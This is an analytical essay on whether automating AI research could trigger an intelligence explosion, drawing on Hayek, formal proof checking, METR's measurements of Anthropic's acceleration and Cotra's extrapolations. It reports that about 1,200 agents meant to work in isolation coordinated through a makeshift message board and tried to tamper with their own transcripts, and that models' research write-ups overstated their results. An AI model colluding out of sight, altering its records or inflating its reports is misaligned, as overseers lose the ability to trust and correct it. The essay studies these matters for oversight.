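In its purest form, the distributed account predicts growth that people can still follow. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) gave a reason to doubt this in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, where he argued that an economy depends on knowledge "not given to anyone in its totality". A shipper knows which steamers are half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. Much of this knowledge is too local and short-lived for any central office to collect.

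In Hayek's example, a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and users all over the world economise or switch to substitutes. Hardly any of them know what caused the shortage, and they don't need to. The market responds as a whole because participants' small fields of vision overlap. The Sumerian scribe in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* likewise served a grain system without understanding the whole of it.

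Markets also resemble chess in that the results are more stable than the steps that lead to them. A shopper can predict that there will be bread tomorrow without knowing which mill will supply the flour. Hayek attributed this stability to people constantly adjusting their plans, with one supplier stepping in when another fails, rather than to random changes cancelling out. In both chess and markets, the prediction relies on agents pursuing a goal, and it is reassuring only if people like the result.

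Markets and bureaucracies are a partial precedent for AI, since they show that people can benefit from a system without understanding it as a whole. But if a factory stops buying tin, anyone can ask the manager why and will probably understand the answer. If AI agents ran the factories, the reasons for individual decisions might become as hard to understand as the whole system. People also had generations to develop courts, accounting rules and central banks, often in response to disasters. A takeoff could change the system faster than people could learn from its failures.

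Hayek's argument more strongly supports the conclusion that an economy can be opaque without a single superior mind. A billion agents, each no more intelligent than a person, could form an economy that nobody could follow. This weakens any version of the distributed account in which comprehensibility is supposed to be an advantage.

Evans and colleagues would respond by building more institutions. They suggest, for example, that a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm, much as branches of government check one another. This could work even if no human fully understood either system. But people would need to be able to trust the auditor, and Chan and colleagues describe the reliable use of AI to oversee AI as an unsolved problem.

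### Checking what people could not find

People can sometimes trust an answer they could not have found themselves. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but confirming that 83 × 97 works takes seconds. When answers are this much easier to check than to find, a superhuman system can be useful even if people cannot understand it.

Mathematics provided the best example in autumn 2026. The AI results that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can become infinite in finite time, a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups, and a batch of hundreds of manuscripts from OpenAI. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof and many of the manuscripts came in a form that the program Lean can check. Lean confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A mathematician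 still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended question, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

Lean's check gives grounds for trusting a proof, regardless of who found it or how. The check also runs at machine speed, so it avoids the growing delay that Hutter's outside observers would face. But a mathematician may accept a checked proof without understanding why the theorem is true, and the check does not help predict what the model will prove next.

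Software is only partly like this. Genewein and colleagues also mention that AI found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. A working attack proves that a flaw exists, but no set of tests can prove that none remain. Chan and colleagues expect progress in biology to depend more on real-world feedback, which is slower, noisier and more expensive. A new drug may need years of trials however good the reasoning behind it, and an economy-wide policy may never be tested under controlled conditions.

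The most important case is the design of the next AI system. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that whoever approves a more intelligent successor must do so without knowing exactly what it will observe, think or do. Approval therefore has to rest on a general argument about how the successor will behave. Engineers may be able to formally state and prove some narrow properties, such as never writing to a certain file. Nobody has a formal statement of what it means for a system to act in people's interests, so engineers can't yet prove that a successor will do so. This problem would exist at any speed, but a fast takeoff would give people less time to solve it and more successors to approve.

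### The warning of September 2026

In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warned governments to prepare before a takeoff begins: "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." Its authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, notes that they also include OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic.

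Chan and colleagues worry that as AI takes over AI research, people will have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. They give the Hugging Face incident as an early example of how oversight can fail. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board and attempted to tamper with their own transcripts. Transcripts are one of the main ways people find out what agents have done, so a system that can interfere with them can be hard to oversee even if its thinking is comprehensible.

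Faster progress also leaves people less time to respond. In the scenario where progress becomes ten times as fast, a year's worth of advances at the 2026 pace takes about five weeks. If a government spent six months reviewing a new system and drafting a response, it would face the equivalent of five more years of progress by the time it acted. Defences may also speed up less than threats. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time.

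Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. They propose that companies report how much of their research AI performs, that independent evaluators examine systems before companies use them internally, and that authorities develop ways to pause particular research workloads. They also recommend emergency plans and war games. They acknowledge that a government could use badly designed rules to favour one company by slowing down its competitors.

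The warning is that an explosion could happen, not that it will. AI might become superhuman in mathematics and cybersecurity long before it does so in general, which would give society more time. AI could also speed up safety research. Several of the authors work for companies that are automating AI research, so they have unusually good information but also an interest in how governments respond. The case for preparing requires only that an explosion is reasonably possible and would unfold faster than institutions can be built, so it does not depend on the authors' authority.

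Reporting rules and emergency plans are useful only if people can foresee something about a takeoff, which means Vinge's wall cannot be completely opaque. These proposals rely on fairly ordinary predictions, such as that AI research will need large data centres and that vaccines will still need factories. These predictions could hold for some time even if nobody could predict what the systems would discover, though a superhuman system might eventually find ways around these requirements.

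## What measurements inside AI laboratories show

Emergency plans for a takeoff also need someone outside the companies who can notice when it starts. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR's evaluators look at internal data on how fast its models were improving and how much AI contributed to the pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

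### Two years of progress in one

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A steady rise on this kind of index corresponds to exponential growth in capability as Cunningham and colleagues define it, so METR's result indicates a higher growth rate rather than a one-off doubling of ability.

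The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. Anthropic may also have sped up more than the others. METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise its staff.

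Unreleased models strengthen the case for acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace. Including the recent internal models makes that interpretation much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that the jump might be temporary, because Mythos Preview may have used an unusual amount of training compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which counts against this explanation. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also raises the concern that Anthropic may optimise for the benchmarks in its own index, which is harder to dismiss.

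METR guesses that about 80 percent of the current acceleration is due to AI, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

The public cannot check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic could redact anything confidential, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers go faster. Partway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without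 that conflict reviewed their work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. None of this suggests that the 80 percent figure is wrong, but readers have to trust METR's account of what caused it.

### A threshold set at twice the old pace

A factor of two also matters under Anthropic's safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy counts AI progress as "dramatically accelerated" if it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

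Anthropic had been more cautious in its August risk report, which said its research was significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but said those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

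The measurements are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. The two organisations may also have estimated different quantities. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the August report compared the current pace with the pace Anthropic would have had without AI, whereas METR's index compares the current pace with the past pace. These comparisons would give different results if anything besides AI had also changed the pace.

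### Why the share of work done by AI is not a speed

Anthropic said in the spring that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of its merged code, according to Tom's Hardware. By September, according to the securities filing, Claude was writing over 90 percent of the company's code contributions. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The ratings behind that estimate came from Anthropic's own models.

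Both figures are shares, and a share can rise to 100 percent while progress barely speeds up. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, two spent writing code and eight spent choosing experiments and waiting for results. If AI wrote all the code instantly, its share of the code would be 100 percent, but the project would still take eight weeks, making it only 1.25 times as fast. AI could also raise its share by doing a lot of extra low-value work. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures, the writer Benjamin Todd expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His forecast is about who does the research, not how fast it goes, so the pace could be twice or fifty times the old one.

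The amount of code merged is a little closer to a measure of speed. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. But in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that on standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase implies that coding agents alone make each researcher more than twice as productive. Giving code a weight of one third in a researcher's output produces a similar result, since eight to the power of one third is two.

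In another of Anthropic's tests, each new model tries to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is real progress on a narrow task. The company's own training code is presumably much better than the test's starting point, so the result gives no reason to expect a 52-fold gain there.

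In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of employees provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. Controlled experiments would be better, but they are getting harder to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes a trial in which developers did some tasks with AI and some without. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. These were probably the people AI helped most, so the trial probably understated the benefit.

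### Research questions that defeated the models

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether AI models can invent a new training method, which one might expect them to be able to do if AI were doing most of the work of improving AI. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to come up with something as good as a recent human-invented method that neither had seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated what they had done. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results provide little evidence about whether models can invent one.

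In July, Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two research questions from papers that people had written but not yet published, and asked the original authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that the agents did not adjust when an approach was obviously not working and were poor at deciding what evidence would settle the question.

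These results conflict with METR's less than they seem to. Both tests left the models to work alone, while Anthropic's researchers can choose the question, notice a dead end and leave the engineering to the models. Such a team could double its pace with models that would fail these tests. The tests also cover only one training method and two research questions, and the models used are no longer the best available, so the results are poor evidence about what AI will be unable to do in 2027. They do suggest that human judgement was still important to AI research in mid-2026.

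### Discoveries that the public can count

Public discoveries offer a check that doesn't require access to a laboratory. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for a change of slope in every series of discoveries they could find. They found a sharp acceleration in software vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematics, and no clear acceleration in optimisation, where researchers try to make a known procedure more efficient.

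| Series | Before | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL | 6 in all of 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Vulnerabilities in cURL | 9 in all of 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| New combinatorics papers per month | 368 on average in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | about 50 Elo points a year | no acceleration |

More discoveries do not always mean proportionally larger effects. In the first half of 2026, the number of published vulnerabilities rose by 45 percent, but the number known to have been exploited rose by only 10 percent. Attackers can exploit a vulnerability months or years after it is published, so the gap may narrow. In mathematics, AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists by August, which Cunningham and Rush call weak evidence of acceleration. Their count predates the hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI released in the autumn.

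Optimisation is the most relevant of the three because better algorithms drive a software intelligence explosion. Two of the series measure the training of small AI models. In the nanoGPT speedrun, competitors try to train a language model to a fixed standard in the least time on fixed hardware. They have cut that time about 700-fold since 2019, but the five contributions credited to AI account for a fairly small share of the reduction. Cunningham and Rush call the lack of acceleration a puzzle, given how often companies announce that AI has improved their algorithms. One possible explanation is that laboratories keep better training methods secret, as they have good reason to do. Another is that companies may have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities than anyone has spent on winning a speedrun.

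No public evidence independently confirms METR's finding in the area where it matters most. The acceleration may well be in secret algorithms, in which case the evidence for it would not be public either.

### Cotra's route to superintelligence within a year

Cotra argues that a doubled pace implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. She works with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If the two used to contribute equally to its growth and training compute still grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. If each used to contribute one unit of growth, the total has to rise from two units to four, and training compute still supplies only one. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

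Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally (σ = 1), progress rises with the square root of labour, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost to labour has to keep growing. Cotra puts the required boost at about tenfold by November and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

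The tenfold boost refers to speed. Cotra asks readers to imagine researchers who live through ten days for every day that passes outside, because a company would gain much less from hiring ten times as many people. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies the same standard to an earlier claim of fourfold productivity. By that standard, Anthropic would be equally happy with its current AI or with no AI and staff who did everything, including meetings, four times as fast. The author thought that very unlikely. Staff may mean something much weaker when asked how much AI increases their productivity.

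The extrapolation to superintelligence within a year also assumes that the acceleration compounds, with better AI speeding up researchers further and the faster research producing better AI sooner. METR's 1.9 is compatible with strong compounding, weak compounding or none. Suppose progress now runs at twice the old speed, and the speed doubles again with each further old year's worth of progress. The next old year's worth takes six months, then three months, then six weeks, and the total never exceeds twelve months. If each one adds only 25 percent to the speed, the total is thirty months. If the speed stays at twice the old rate, each one takes six months and the total grows without limit.

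Even maintaining the doubled rate is demanding. Suppose that research staff and experimental computing had each been doubling every year and contribute equally to research effort. To keep algorithms improving 2.5 times as fast as before, research effort has to double two and a half times a year instead of once. Growth in computing still supplies half a doubling. Labour has to supply the remaining two doublings, which requires labour itself to double four times because it has only half the weight. Hiring provides one of those four and AI must provide the other three, so the boost to each researcher has to grow eightfold every year to prevent a slowdown.

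The boost that staff reported rose from about fourfold for Mythos Preview in the spring to about twelvefold in November, which is close to that pace. But these answers are informal and may not measure the same thing. The boost would have to grow even faster to produce the compounding that Cotra describes.

The extrapolation could fail for several reasons. The boost could level off once AI has taken over the engineering and only human judgement remains, as the tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues might lead us to expect. By the third step of the example, which lasts six weeks, a three-month training run would also hold up progress unless companies found enough improvements that needed no new run. And scores on well-specified tasks could keep rising without AI systems gaining the abilities that would make them superintelligent.

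A shortage of experiments looks somewhat less likely to stop AI research from accelerating than it did before. When σ is 0.5 and the weights are equal, no amount of labour can more than double research effort. If AI really has made algorithms improve two to three times as fast, that version of the bottleneck is hard to defend. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But this is only weak support, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and Cotra's estimate of the boost already assumes σ = 1.

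### Four ways to average a doubled rate

METR's figure compares average speeds before and after October 2025. Very different paths could produce the same average. Each path in the table makes as much progress in the first year as the old speed would have produced in two, but the paths differ after that. The last column assumes that progress started at the old speed and followed a hyperbolic curve.

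| | One-off jump | Lasting faster exponential | Steadily rising speed | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress after 1 year, in old years | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Speed at that point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.9 |
| Progress after 18 months | 2.5 | 3 | 3.75 | infinite since month 15 |
| Progress after 2 years | 3 | 4 | 6 | |

The current rate of improvement could distinguish between these possibilities, which an average over a year can't. If Anthropic's models were now improving at the old rate, the company would have had a one-time jump. If they were improving at five times that rate, the company would be very close to the limits of the equation. Internal scores from each quarter would help more than a longer average, though a quarter contains few new models, so the estimates would be noisy.

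Exponential growth could become faster without any feedback. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it. Capability growth could speed up in the same way if a training method that improves quickly replaced one that improves slowly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models. Such a change raises the growth rate once, and the rate then stays constant until someone finds another method that improves faster.

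Recognising an explosion requires knowing whether each improvement in AI speeds up the next by more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down. Estimates of algorithmic progress that exclude growth in hardware would help most. METR saw such estimates, but Anthropic would not let it publish them. A company could also withhold its newest model from a random group of researchers for a few weeks and compare how much they achieved with what their colleagues achieved using it. Repeating the trial with the next model would show whether the boost was growing. Cunningham and colleagues list further data that they would like laboratories to release.

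The measurements cannot refute Naam's view that the feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, is too weak to sustain itself. Staff and hardware have both grown so far, and even a weak loop can double the pace of progress while companies are automating more of their research. A slowdown in the supply of chips would be the most informative event. If progress kept accelerating while staff and hardware stayed level, the feedback from AI would have to be responsible.

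### What the "self" is

The loop that METR measured consists of a company's researchers, a large number of AI agents and a growing stock of chips. The distributed account describes this kind of loop, which is quite different from a machine that redesigns itself. But the loop's composition does not determine its speed, and the data do not rule out the rising growth rates of the classical account. Cotra's point about hiring also counts against any version of the distributed account that attributes all of the acceleration to the number of workers. If no amount of hiring could have doubled Anthropic's pace, then AI contributes something besides extra workers, perhaps simply because agents are quick and need no time to get to know one another.

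Eryk Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. Any automatic loop needs a signal to replace human judgement about what counts as better. Mathematics and programming often have a good one because a program can check the answer, and companies have trained their models heavily on such tasks. Choosing a research question has no equivalent signal. Salvaggio compares a loop without outside direction to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, because agents that share the same training would converge on the same ideas and amplify them.

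This is a serious objection to a loop made entirely of copies of one model, and the copying in Wang and colleagues' large teams is an example of the problem. It applies less strongly to Anthropic, where the system improving itself is the whole company, including people who still provide much of the direction and experiments that return information no model contained beforehand.

Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends partly on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues note that some people use the term whenever AI helps to improve AI, some only when the feedback makes growth faster than exponential, and others only when the process is fully autonomous. Anthropic meets the first definition but not the third, and METR's figures do not show whether it meets the second. As AI makes more of the decisions about what to try next, the company will come closer to meeting the third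 definition, and also to the conditions under which Salvaggio's objection is strongest.
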